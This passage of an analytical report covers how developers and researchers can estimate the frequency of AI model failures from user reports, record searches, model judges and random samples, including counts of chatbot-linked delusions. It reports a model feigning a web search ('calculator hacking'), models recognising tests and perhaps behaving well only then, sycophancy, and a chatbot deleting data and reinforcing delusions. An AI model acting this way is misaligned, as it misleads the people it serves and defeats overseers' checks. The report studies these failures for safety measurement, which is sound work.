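OpenAI's investigation may have missed something. In January 2026 a user reported a fault in a security step that ran before the program started, along with its cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026), the fault had been present since a release on 1 October, throughout the investigation. The fault appeared too late to explain the complaints from September, but it shows that a developer's failure to find a cause does not prove users wrong.

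### Why programmers are unusually good reporters

Programmers made most of the complaints in the Claude Code and Codex cases, and they are better placed than other users to notice and report problems. Bad code often fails to run, or fails a test, within minutes. Programmers give the model similar jobs day after day, so they can compare its work with last month's. Their tools also keep logs. TechRadar (2026) reports that violations caught by one automatic check in Laurenzo's logs, which flagged Claude giving up early or asking for needless permission, rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. Programmers also know how to write a bug report, and they can post it on a public tracker that the developer's engineers read.

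Even programmers lose much of this advantage when they are not watching the model work. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who said that drops in quality are obvious in interactive use but stay "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work.

A woman who asks Claude how to settle a quarrel with her sister cannot test the advice and has no earlier answer to compare it with, so she cannot tell if the model reasons a little less and its advice becomes slightly shallower. She would notice Thai characters mid-sentence, but most of the faults in 2025 and 2026 were less conspicuous. A developer whose users caught two declines in coding should not assume that users would catch a similar decline in medical or legal answers.

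The successes may also make complaints about coding look more reliable than they are. Companies are more likely to publish a detailed account when they have found a cause, so these cases do not show how often such complaints are right.

### What makes a complaint informative

A single well-documented report can be more useful than a doubling in the number of complaints. The most useful thing to include is an example that somebody else can reproduce, with the exact prompt, answer, version and settings. One failed attempt to reproduce a fault is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, an engineer has to try about 370 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For faults like that, it helps more if engineers can trace the report to the original request. OpenAI's new feedback command, for example, let engineers trace a reported conversation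 to the hardware that had handled it.

The report should also identify the model that answered, which may not be the one the user chose. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed some prompts to the less capable Opus 4.8. Deeplearning.ai explained in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that even professional testers could not readily tell which model they were getting.

The date a problem began is useful because developers know what they changed and when. If Anthropic had compared the jump in complaints on 29 August with a full list of that day's changes, including the routine ones, it might have found the cause of the worst misrouting sooner. Dates from logs are better than dates from memory, since people may take days to notice a decline. But a large service changes so often that almost any date will match some change, so engineers still have to undo the suspected one and see whether the problem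 stops.

Agreement between users is strong evidence only if they had not seen one another's reports. In an OpenAI forum thread called *Codex is rapidly degrading*, one person says that Codex keeps hanging and asks whether there is an outage. Another finds it almost unusable for even the smallest tasks, and a third writes only "Me too". Their apparent agreement is weak evidence because the first two describe different problems and the thread's title had already suggested to all three that Codex was getting worse.

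Several similar reports are much stronger evidence of a problem if users wrote them independently. If a developer gets 200 reports a day and one in 1,000 normally mentions foreign characters, five or more independent reports of foreign characters would occur by chance on about one day in 440,000. If four of the five users were repeating what the first had posted, the developer has only one independent report, and at least one occurs by chance on 18% of days. Reports are most likely to be independent when users sent them privately, in their own words, before the problem became news. For Claude Code, that would mean the feedback from March, before Laurenzo posted her analysis.

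## What a count, or the absence of reports, says about frequency

A developer that has received no reports of a problem can still calculate an upper limit on how common it is, but only with an estimate of the reporting rate. Without false reports, the expected count is simply N p r (conversations times prevalence times reporting rate). If each conversation has the same small, independent chance of producing a report, the chance of receiving none at all is

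P(no reports) = (1 − p r)^N ≈ e^(−N p r)

This chance falls to 5% when N p r is about 3. If the problem were any more common than that, the developer would have had at least a 95% chance of receiving a report. The 95% upper bound on prevalence is therefore about

3/(N r)

For ten million conversations and no reports, the bound depends on r as follows:

| Share of occurrences that users report | Upper bound on prevalence | Occurrences that could have gone unreported |
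|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 in 3.3 million | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 330 | 30,000 |

The developer has the same data in every row, and only the assumption about users differs. In the earlier invented example, users reported 1 in 10,000 wrong drug doses, so 10,000 wrong doses would produce one report on average, with a 37% chance of producing none.

The formula also works for small counts, with 4.7 in place of the 3 for one report and 6.3 for two. A developer that received two reports in ten million conversations, and believed that users report one occurrence in 100, could say that the problem affects at most about 1 conversation in 16,000.

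Conversations are not independent, because someone who never reports anything may use the model every day. If the ten million conversations came from 200,000 people, counting people is safer. If one affected person in 100 makes a report, the bound is then 1 person in 670. The reporting rate is also an average, which can hide a group that never reports. If adults complain about a fault and children don't, a lack of reports puts a bound on how often adults encounter it but not on how often children do.

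### Deciding whether an unreported problem is common or rare

Bayes' rule shows how much a lack of reports should change an analyst's mind. Suppose the analyst starts by thinking it equally likely that a fault occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000 or in 1 in a million. After a period with no reports, the probability that the fault is the common one is

P(common | no reports) = P(no reports | common) / [P(no reports | common) + P(no reports | rare)]

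In ten million conversations, the common fault would occur 10,000 times and the rare one 10 times.

| Reporting rate | Chance of no reports if common | Chance of no reports if rare | Probability that it is common, given no reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 99% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 99.9% | 27% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 99.99% | 47.5% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 99.999% | 49.8% |

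If users report one occurrence in 1,000, the lack of reports practically rules out the common fault. If they report one in a million, the analyst learns almost nothing, because either fault would nearly always go unreported.

If an analyst doesn't know the reporting rate, an absence of reports can be evidence that users rarely report the fault, as well as evidence that the fault is rare. Suppose there is an 80% chance that users report one occurrence in 100, and a 20% chance that they can hardly recognise the fault and report only one in a million. After ten million conversations without a report, the probability that the fault is common falls from 50% to about 18%, and the probability that users can hardly recognise it rises from 20% to about 35%.

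If there are still no reports after 100 million conversations, the probability that the fault is common rises again, to about 27%. With that much use, even a rare fault should have produced about one report if users could recognise it. The lack of reports therefore suggests that they can't, in which case the fault might well be common.

### When a clean track record is good evidence

The track record argument, which infers good behaviour from wide use and few reports of trouble, is strongest for ruling out problems that would be very common. Anthropic, for example, used it to argue against *consistent* misbehaviour by its earlier models. If a model misbehaved in 1% of a billion conversations, it would do so 10 million times. Even if people reported only one occurrence in a million, the developer would expect 10 reports, and the chance of receiving none would be about 0.005%.

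In that calculation, each of the 10 million occurrences has an independent chance of being discovered. But if the misbehaviour looks like honest work to everyone who sees it, users all miss it for the same reason, and the chances are not independent. An absence of reports from a billion conversations is then little more reassuring than from a thousand.

An absence of reports is the strongest evidence that a specific failure is rare when users would surely notice and report it. Suppose a coding assistant has worked in 50 million sessions in which it could have deleted a company's live database, and there is good evidence that customers report at least half of all wrongful deletions. If no one has reported one, wrongful deletions occur in at most about 1 session in 8 million. If the failure were instead a subtle security flaw that customers report only once per 100,000 occurrences, 50 million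 sessions without a report would be compatible with one flaw in every 170 sessions.

Someone at the company must also have looked for the reports and been able to recognise them. In August 2025, Anthropic could not at first tell truthful complaints about a routing fault from the usual variation in feedback.

A good record also applies only to the situations in which people have used the model. Suppose a model had unsupervised control of a bank account in only 100 of ten million past conversations. Even if the account owners would have reported every theft, the absence of reports would show only that the model steals in at most about 3% of such situations. That would be poor evidence that banks could safely use a successor every day.

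Developers should be cautious about assuming that people report serious harm, because even doctors often don't. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated how many side effects went unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. The median was only somewhat lower, at 85%, in 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

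If those reporting rates applied to a chatbot, ten million conversations without a report would give an upper bound on the problem's frequency of between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 67,000 conversations. Reporting rates are probably lower for many chatbot problems, since people usually have no doctor to help them recognise what went wrong.

### Comparing complaints about different models

When there are reports about several models, an analyst can try to cancel out the reporting rate instead of estimating it. The reporting odds ratio, which the French researchers applied to statins, is one way of doing so. Suppose a public complaints site has received these reports:

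| | About flattery | About anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 970 |
| All other models | 100 | 9,900 |

reporting odds ratio = (30/970) / (100/9,900) ≈ 3.1

The odds that a complaint concerns flattery are about three times as high for Model A as for the rest. To find the margin of error, the analyst takes the natural logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

√(1/30 + 1/970 + 1/100 + 1/9,900) ≈ 0.21

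This gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 4.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

Two kinds of uneven reporting don't change the ratio. If Model A's users are twice as likely to report any problem, both numbers in the first row double. If people seldom report flattery whichever model they use, both numbers in the first column shrink by the same proportion. But if a newspaper story about Model A's flattery prompts more reports of it, only the 30 increases, and the ratio rises.

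Even without such a story, the ratio does not measure how often Model A flatters people. If its developer fixed half of the other problems and left the flattery alone, the 970 reports of other problems would fall to 485 and the ratio would double to 6.1, even though Model A flattered people as often as before.

Unrelated complaints can also hide a real difference. Drug-safety specialists call this masking. Suppose Model A gives a politically embarrassing answer that goes viral and attracts another 970 complaints. Complaints about problems other than flattery double to 1,940, and the ratio halves to about 1.5, with an interval of 1.0 to 2.3. Users get as much flattery as before, but an analyst who follows up only the strongest signals may now ignore the flattery.

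A scandal about a rival can have the same effect. If it adds 300 flattery reports to the comparison group, Model A's original ratio falls from 3.1 to about 0.8, and Model A looks slightly less prone to flattery than average.

To correct for this, the analyst can recalculate the ratio without the viral complaints, or with only the reports from before the story. The analyst should choose the exclusion rule before seeing how it changes the result, because with enough rules to choose from, almost any model can be made to look good. If the ratio stays high, the analyst should then read the reported conversations.

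### Estimating how many problems remain unreported

The reporting odds ratio can compare only problems that somebody has reported. Capture-recapture can estimate how many problems exist in total. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch more and check what share are marked. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

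Two reporting channels can take the place of the two catches. Suppose a developer's feedback form has revealed 60 distinct problems and a public forum has revealed 40, with 20 appearing in both. The form found half of the forum's problems, so its 60 are probably about half of the total:

estimated total = 60 × 40 / 20 = 120

Users have reported 80 different problems through the two channels, which leaves about 40 unreported. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and a standard 95% interval for the total runs from about 90 to 146.

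The method assumes that a problem's appearance in one channel does not affect its chance of appearing in the other. Publicity breaks this assumption. Suppose a journalist writes about 20 problems that users had reported only through the form, and people then post about them on the forum. The forum's total rises to 60 and the overlap to 40, so the estimate falls to 60 × 60 / 40 = 90. The developer would conclude that only 10 problems remain unreported instead of 40, although nobody has reported a new problem.

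The estimate will also be too low if some problems are much easier to notice than others. Suppose a model has 40 conspicuous problems, each with a 90% chance of appearing in each channel, and 400 obscure ones with a 5% chance. Each channel will find about 56 problems, and about 33 will appear in both, so the estimated total is 94 when the true total is 440. Problems that nobody can recognise don't affect the estimate, so it would still be 94 if there were another 1,000 of them.

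The estimate will instead be too high when the two channels serve different people. Programmers on a bug tracker and patients on a health forum, for example, will report few of the same problems, and a small overlap raises the estimate. But analysts of user reports usually have more reason to worry that the estimate is too low, because publicity and obscurity both lower it.

### Public counts of chatbot-linked delusions

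Delusions linked to chatbots have attracted a lot of publicity, and people who have them often can't recognise them as delusions. The press often calls them "AI psychosis", though *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review from August 2026, notes that this is not an established diagnosis.

In May 2025, conversations with ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto, that he and the chatbot had invented a kind of mathematics that could break encryption. He warned government authorities in the United States and Canada. He stopped believing this after he took the claims to Google's Gemini, whose replies eventually described them as impossible. Brooks told his story to the New York Times. James, a man in upstate New York who had spent $900 on a computer setup to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, read the article and realised that the same thing had happened to him. *AI chatbots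 upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (KIOS, 2026) describes both cases.

Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the Observer newspaper, describes a man whose illness took months for anyone to connect with a chatbot. Jim, a sign-maker in the west of England, was detained in a psychiatric facility in April 2025 after weeks of long conversations with Grok. He had suspected the chatbot but could not explain his fears, and his family encouraged him to use his laptop because nothing else kept him still. He made the connection months later, when he came across an article about the Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences.

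Without those articles, James and Jim might never have been counted, however ill they were. The Human Line's founder, Étienne Brisson, also found cases by contacting people who had described such experiences online, according to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT gli diceva che non era pazzo*. The group's total therefore depends partly on how many people posted their stories and how many of them Brisson could reach.

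Journalists have collected several other counts. Gizmodo used a public records request to obtain complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Audience Intelligence cites a BBC investigation's figure for the Human Line. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises an October 2026 report by the Wall Street Journal.

| Source | Count | What it includes |
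|---|---|---|
| FTC complaints, from Gizmodo | 93 in a year | Every complaint about ChatGPT, including subscriptions and scam websites |
| The Human Line, from Pulitzer Center | 376 | Self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving any leading chatbot |
| The Human Line, from Audience Intelligence | 414 | Cases the group had documented when the BBC reported |
| New York Times | Nearly 50 | Mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT |
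| The Observer, from Pulitzer Center | At least 26 | Lawsuits and reported cases alleging wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm |
| Wall Street Journal, from Digital Trends | At least 9 | Seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 |

Adding these numbers would count some people several times. Brooks spoke to the New York Times, helps run the Human Line and sued OpenAI in November 2025, so he could be in three of the rows.

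Capture-recapture cannot correct for the overlap, because the sources are not independent. James recognised his delusion by reading a newspaper, and journalists looking for cases can ask the Human Line. Somebody who appears in one source is much more likely to appear in another, which would make the estimated total too low. People who still believe what the chatbot told them are unlikely to appear in any of these sources unless a relative reports them or they end up in court.

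The FTC figure is especially easy to misread because a person who believes ChatGPT is a sentient being in need of rescue has no reason to complain about it to a consumer agency. The 93 complaints included some from users who knew something had gone wrong, such as one whose dog fell ill after ChatGPT gave bad advice on feeding a puppy, and others who had difficulty cancelling a subscription.

### What patient records add

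Doctors can notice delusions that patients do not recognise, so medical records avoid part of this problem. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". The researchers judged that chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for the mental illness of 38 patients. Petrova (2026) reports in *AI and mental health* that delusions worsened in 11 of them.

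Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, did a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They looked for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two researchers then read the notes. They found 28 patients whose chatbot use had made their psychosis worse, or 0.013% of the 215,712.

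Both searches could find a case only if staff had asked about chatbots or the patient had mentioned one, and someone had recorded it. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, thinks far more cases went undetected. He also attributes part of the rise over time to growing awareness among staff, so publicity affects medical records too.

A New York Times survey of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists suggests that the number of cases found may depend a lot on who is asking. One respondent, a Vanderbilt psychologist, had seen seven patients in one year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI (Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*). That is a quarter of the number Bergson and colleagues found across the whole medical centre in more than three years. She may see an unusual number of patients with psychosis, or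 her colleagues may not have been asking about chatbots.

Even a doctor's note does not establish that a chatbot caused the illness. The researchers judged that a chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients and had brought on new symptoms in only three, who were previously healthy. In another six, AI had become the subject of the delusion.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had a drug-induced manic episode. The chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. He would have been ill without it, though perhaps less severely or for a shorter time. A simple count of cases cannot properly record this kind of partial effect.

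### OpenAI's estimate

OpenAI did not have to rely on user reports, because it could search its users' conversations. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania.

WIRED magazine, not OpenAI, calculated the widely quoted figure of 560,000 people by applying the 0.07% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering*.

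OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer percentage. By June 2026 it was reporting more than 900 million weekly users, according to *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). Applying the old percentage to that number gives 630,000 users, but there is little reason to think the share stayed the same with more users and different models.

OpenAI's 0.07% figure could be much too high or too low. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to detect a useful share of such rare conversations. Suppose that 0.02% of users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system detects 80% of them. It would reach 0.07% by wrongly flagging only one in every 1,850 of the remaining users, and more than three-quarters of the people it flagged would be false alarms. If it instead made no false alarms but missed half of the real cases, the true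 share would be 0.14%.

Outsiders can't tell which is closer. A member of the council that advises OpenAI on well-being told the Observer that council members don't know how the company arrived at the figure. OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects these conversations.

The estimate also covers only one week at a time. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000 people, if the same people showed signs every week, to 29 million, if they were different people each week. The weekly share alone does not show where in that range the total falls.

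Signs of psychosis in a conversation do not show that ChatGPT caused them. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical of the world's population, about 2.7 million of them would have the illness, nearly five times the 560,000 users OpenAI found showing signs of psychosis. The two numbers are not directly comparable, because many people with schizophrenia would not show signs in any given week. Still, OpenAI could have found 560,000 such users even if ChatGPT had never harmed anyone.

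Some of them may have received good replies that helped them seek treatment. Others may have been harmed without showing any sign that OpenAI's system recognises. For example, a man who calmly discusses mathematics he believes is revolutionary might not appear to be in an emergency.

Estimating the harm more closely would require knowing how many of these users received a reply that made matters worse, a number OpenAI did not publish. It said that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but not how common they had been. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI's automated grading found the new model's replies unsatisfactory 8% of the time. That rate can't be applied to the 560,000 users, because OpenAI warns that it chose the test conversations to be hard and that the error rates are not representative of ordinary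 use. Clinicians also often disagree about such replies. Those who rated a separate set for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

The 0.013% reported by Bergson and colleagues is a share of mental health patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's 0.01% is a share of messages. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's figures, presumably because these two percentages are close, but that is not evidence that either is right. A match is just as easy to find for the Danish study. Its 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, exactly the share of weekly ChatGPT users that OpenAI flagged. That match is not evidence that the figures are right either, and most of the 38 did not have worsened delusions.

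### What range is defensible

The ratio of the Human Line's 414 cases to the 560,000 users, about one in 1,350, is not a reporting rate. The cases built up over a long period and involve several companies' chatbots, while the 560,000 are users of one chatbot in one week, most of whom may never have been harmed by it.

The Human Line's cases support a minimum in the hundreds for people who believe, or whose families believe, that a chatbot contributed to a psychiatric emergency. Most of these cases are the reporters' own accounts. The minimum is much lower for cases that clinicians or researchers have assessed. The two record searches found 39 patients with worsened delusions or psychosis, and neither could prove that the chatbot was responsible.

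The Danish records allow a rough estimate of how many such cases there might be elsewhere. About 1.4 million people live in the Central Denmark Region, and the search found 11 patients with worsened delusions in less than three years of records. The same rate among 800 million people would give around 6,000 cases. The number recorded could be much lower in countries where few people see a psychiatrist. The number of people affected could be much higher than 6,000, since many people in the region did not use chatbots and the notes probably missed most cases among those who did.

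The top of the range is the 560,000 people whom OpenAI's system flags each week. If ChatGPT made 1% of them worse, that would be 5,600 people in a week, and 10% would be 56,000. OpenAI has not published evidence for choosing between these percentages, and nobody outside the company has any. The system may also miss people, so 560,000 is not a strict upper limit.

Chatbots have very likely caused or worsened delusions in more people than the few dozen in the records of two health systems, and the number could be in the thousands or the hundreds of thousands. A journalist who wants a single figure would do better to give two and say what each one counts. For example, the Human Line has collected about 400 self-reported cases, and OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

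Shah and Morrin say that measuring how often chatbots contribute to psychosis will take studies that follow whole populations over time. Such studies would have to be very large. Suppose that 25 in every 100,000 people who don't use chatbots develop psychosis in a year, and that heavy use raises this to 30. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would have to follow about 1.7 million people in each group for a year. They would also have to allow for the possibility that people who are becoming ill use chatbots more.

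## Looking for problems without waiting for reports

Developers can find many unreported problems by reading conversations that nobody complained about. Outsiders rarely have the conversations, but they can test a model themselves or recruit volunteers. The right method depends on why users are silent:

| Why users are silent | Method | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| They can't tell that an answer is wrong | Specialists or model judges read a random sample | Very rare failures, and errors the reader can't recognise |
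| They enjoyed the answer | The same, with instructions to ignore the user's reaction | Harm that happens outside the chat |
| They see only their own answer | Paired prompts that differ only in who is asking | Differences nobody thought to test |
| The harm appears later | Questions to users weeks afterwards | People who don't reply |
| They are unhappy but don't tell the company | A search for conversations where the user's mood worsens | Users who stay cheerful |

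Researchers can also plant errors in a chatbot's answers, with the participants' consent, to measure the reporting rate itself.

### Random samples

In a random sample, every conversation has the same chance of selection, whatever the user thought of it. If a problem has prevalence p and the reviewer catches a share s of the cases, a 95% chance of finding at least one case requires about this many conversations:

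3/(p s)

If a problem occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, a reviewer needs to read about 3,000 randomly sampled conversations to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, or about 6,000 if the reviewer catches half of the cases.

When a review finds no cases, the upper limit on how common the problem is comes from the same formula as for an absence of reports, with s, the share of cases the reviewer catches, in place of the reporting rate. s can be thousands of times larger than that rate. If users report one occurrence in 10,000 and a reviewer catches half, finding no cases in 2,000 random conversations sets as tight a limit as receiving no reports from ten million.

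Measuring how common a problem is takes a much larger sample than finding it. Three cases in 3,000 conversations are compatible with a prevalence anywhere from 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 340. A reviewer needs roughly 100 cases to get within about 20% of the true figure, which means reading about 100,000 conversations at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Few companies would pay doctors or lawyers to read that many, so model judges do most of the reading.

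OpenAI used a GPT-5 model to check about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 for 20 kinds of misbehaviour (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). One was "calculator hacking", in which the model being judged used its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched the web. This first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the judge found it about 35 times per 100,000 with GPT-5.4. A user who gets the right total has no reason to report it.

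The team also used real conversations to test models before release. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had the new model write the next reply and gave that reply to the judge. No user saw these replies, so the results did not depend on anyone's reaction. When a behaviour's rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the test had predicted the direction 84% of the time. But its frequency estimates for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The estimate for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, apparently because the test setup differed from the real service.

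Random sampling also tends to miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers can improve the odds by reading more of the conversations that look suspicious. OpenAI, for example, has a tool called LASER that picks out the most useful conversations for safety evaluation.

Suppose ten million conversations contain 100 cases of a problem, and a filter selects 100,000 conversations that contain 60 of them. A reviewer who reads 5,000 of the selected conversations will find about three cases, whereas 5,000 random conversations would have only a 5% chance of containing one. Since the reviewer read a twentieth of the selection, multiplying by 20 correctly gives an estimate of 60 cases. But the estimate will miss the other 40 unless the reviewer also samples the conversations the filter rejected.

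### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

When a problem is rare, even a good judge is wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose the problem occurs in 1 conversation in 1,000, and the judge catches 80% of the cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations. In 100,000 conversations, the results would be:

| | Problem present | Problem absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 999 | 1,079 |
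| Not flagged | 20 | 98,901 | 98,921 |

Only 80 of the 1,079 flags, or about 7%, are correct. A company that published the judge's raw figure would report the problem in 1.08% of conversations, more than ten times the true rate.

An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can recover the true rate:

true share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

If an LLM judge flags 1.079% of cases, catches 80% of real problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other cases, the estimated true rate of problems is (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The judge's error rates are estimated by comparing its labels with people's labels on the same set of examples, and the margin of error has to allow for the limited size of that set.

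For rare problems, this margin can be very large. If the analyst believed the false-flag rate was 1.05% instead of 1%, the estimate would fall to 1 in 2,700, and at 1.1% it would be negative. A check on 1,000 problem-free conversations that produced ten false flags would be compatible with any rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%, a range far too wide for this estimate.

Having people read the flagged conversations is safer. In the example, they would read 1,079 conversations and confirm 80 cases. Dividing 80 by the 80% catch rate gives 100, the true number of cases, without using the false-flag rate. Reading 1,079 random conversations would turn up only about one case, so the judge saves a lot of work even though 93% of its flags are wrong. The catch rate is harder to check because the missed cases are hidden among the unflagged conversations. Reviewers would have to read about 15,000 unflagged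 conversations for a 95% chance of finding a missed case.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, relied on this assumption when it used GPT-5.4 to decide which of 65,704 pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. It estimated the error rates from 164 pairs. GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94.

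Assuming that a judge has the same error rates on every model is especially risky when an analyst compares two models. If a judge catches 80% of one model's errors but only 40% of another's, perhaps because the second model writes more smoothly, the second will appear to make half as many errors when the true rates are equal. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a case like this in a test on biology questions. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Applying the same judge error rates to both models there could make the better model look worse, with a margin of error that seemed to rule out chance. An analyst comparing models therefore needs human labels for each of them.

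### Searching where the user's mood worsens

OpenAI has also used model judges to search for conversations in which the user's mood worsens. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how the judges assess whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that could have caused the change, quote their evidence, and then group the cases by theme. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to include violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

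The user's reaction can reveal an error that is hard to see in the answer. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data but did not make clear whether it should delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and provided no backup, and the user complained that all their data was gone. A judge who saw only the code might have thought it was fine. In another case, ChatGPT told a user who had just felt a strong earthquake that there was no evidence of a recent one nearby. The user questioned this several times, and ChatGPT repeated it each time.

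Searching only conversations where the user's mood worsened would miss most violations, even if violations were twice as common there. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation compared with 1% of the rest, then 1,000 conversations will contain two violations where the mood worsened and nine where it didn't. The search could find at most 18% of the total. The true difference in rates may also be less than twofold, because a judge may be more likely to conclude that ChatGPT did something wrong when it sees that the user is upset.

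OpenAI tested the judges by comparing their verdicts with human experts' labels on a mix of real conversations and deliberate attempts to make ChatGPT misbehave. The judges rated severity from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closer to the experts' than those of the older models o3 and o1. GPT-5 also had the highest F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of problems found.

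The test set contained more problems than ordinary traffic does, which makes any judge look better. A judge that catches 80% of problems and wrongly flags 1% of other conversations would have an F1 score of 0.88 if half of all conversations had problems. If only 1 in 1,000 did, the same judge would score 0.14. The test is good evidence that newer judges are better than older ones, but it does not show what share of a judge's flags would be right in everyday use.

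The main gap in the search is harm that pleases the user. A man whose chatbot tells him his business plan is brilliant becomes more cheerful, so nothing prompts the judge to look for a cause. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user had ChatGPT polish a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge caught the conversation only because the messages described the sender's distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", and it would have missed a scam written in a happier tone.

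Developers could also search for users who become unusually enthusiastic. Most of those conversations would be harmless, but some would have problems that a search for unhappy users would miss. To estimate how common flattery is, developers would still need a random sample of conversations, reviewed by someone other than the user being flattered. Expert testers sensed that something was off about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before OpenAI released it, although users in the trial liked it.

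### Paired prompts and later questions

Researchers can find unequal treatment with pairs of prompts that differ in a single detail, such as the candidate's gender in Born and colleagues' study of salary advice.

Models can often detect that invented prompts are tests, a problem that using real conversations largely avoids. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from each set of standard tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. A model that detects a fairness test might treat everyone equally only during the test. A developer could reduce this risk by taking a random sample of real questions, changing only the name or a pronoun in each, and generating answers to both versions. This would also show how large the gap in treatment is for the questions people actually ask.

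Some harm appears only after the conversation ends. Someone may regret sending a message once the reply arrives, or learn that the model gave them the wrong filing deadline when the court rejects their papers. A developer could ask a random sample of users a few questions three or four weeks later, including some whose conversations looked harmless, for comparison. The three-week experiment with flattering and neutral chatbots is a small example of following users over time, though its questions covered their satisfaction and relationships, not regret over specific advice.

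Users who are embarrassed may not reply when a developer asks them about problems. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 users whether they regret following its chatbot's advice, and 200 of them do. If 10% of those 200 reply, along with 20% of the others, the developer will receive 180 replies, and about 11% of them will mention regret, although the true share is 20%. Because the developer knows how many people it asked, it can calculate that the true share lies between 2%, if none of the people who didn't reply had regrets, and 84%, if all of them did. A range that wide is a good reason to publish the response rate and to pay people for replying.

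Asking users later does not help when they never learn the truth. A user who still believes a conspiracy theory a month later will say the chatbot was helpful.

### Measuring the reporting rate with planted errors

If researchers know which answers contain errors, they can count how many people report those errors. *Is That Clear?* (2026) measured separately whether participants noticed a fault and whether they named it. They read a chatbot's paragraphs, some of them faulty, and could accept them or ask for changes. For some participants, the chatbot had first asked clarifying questions.

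| What participants said about a faulty paragraph | Accepted it | Named the error |
|---|---|---|
| They had noticed the error | 24% | 72% |
| They had only suspected something was wrong | 90% | 4% or less |
| They had noticed nothing | 92% | 4% or less |

Participants whose chatbot asked no questions noticed the error in half of the faulty responses. If they named 72% of the errors they noticed, they named the error in about 36% of faulty responses. In another 23%, they suspected a problem but almost never said what it was. Clarifying questions may have made people less alert. Participants named only 23% of errors close to something the chatbot had asked about, compared with 37% of other errors. Answering a question about a detail may have made them assume that the chatbot had got it right.

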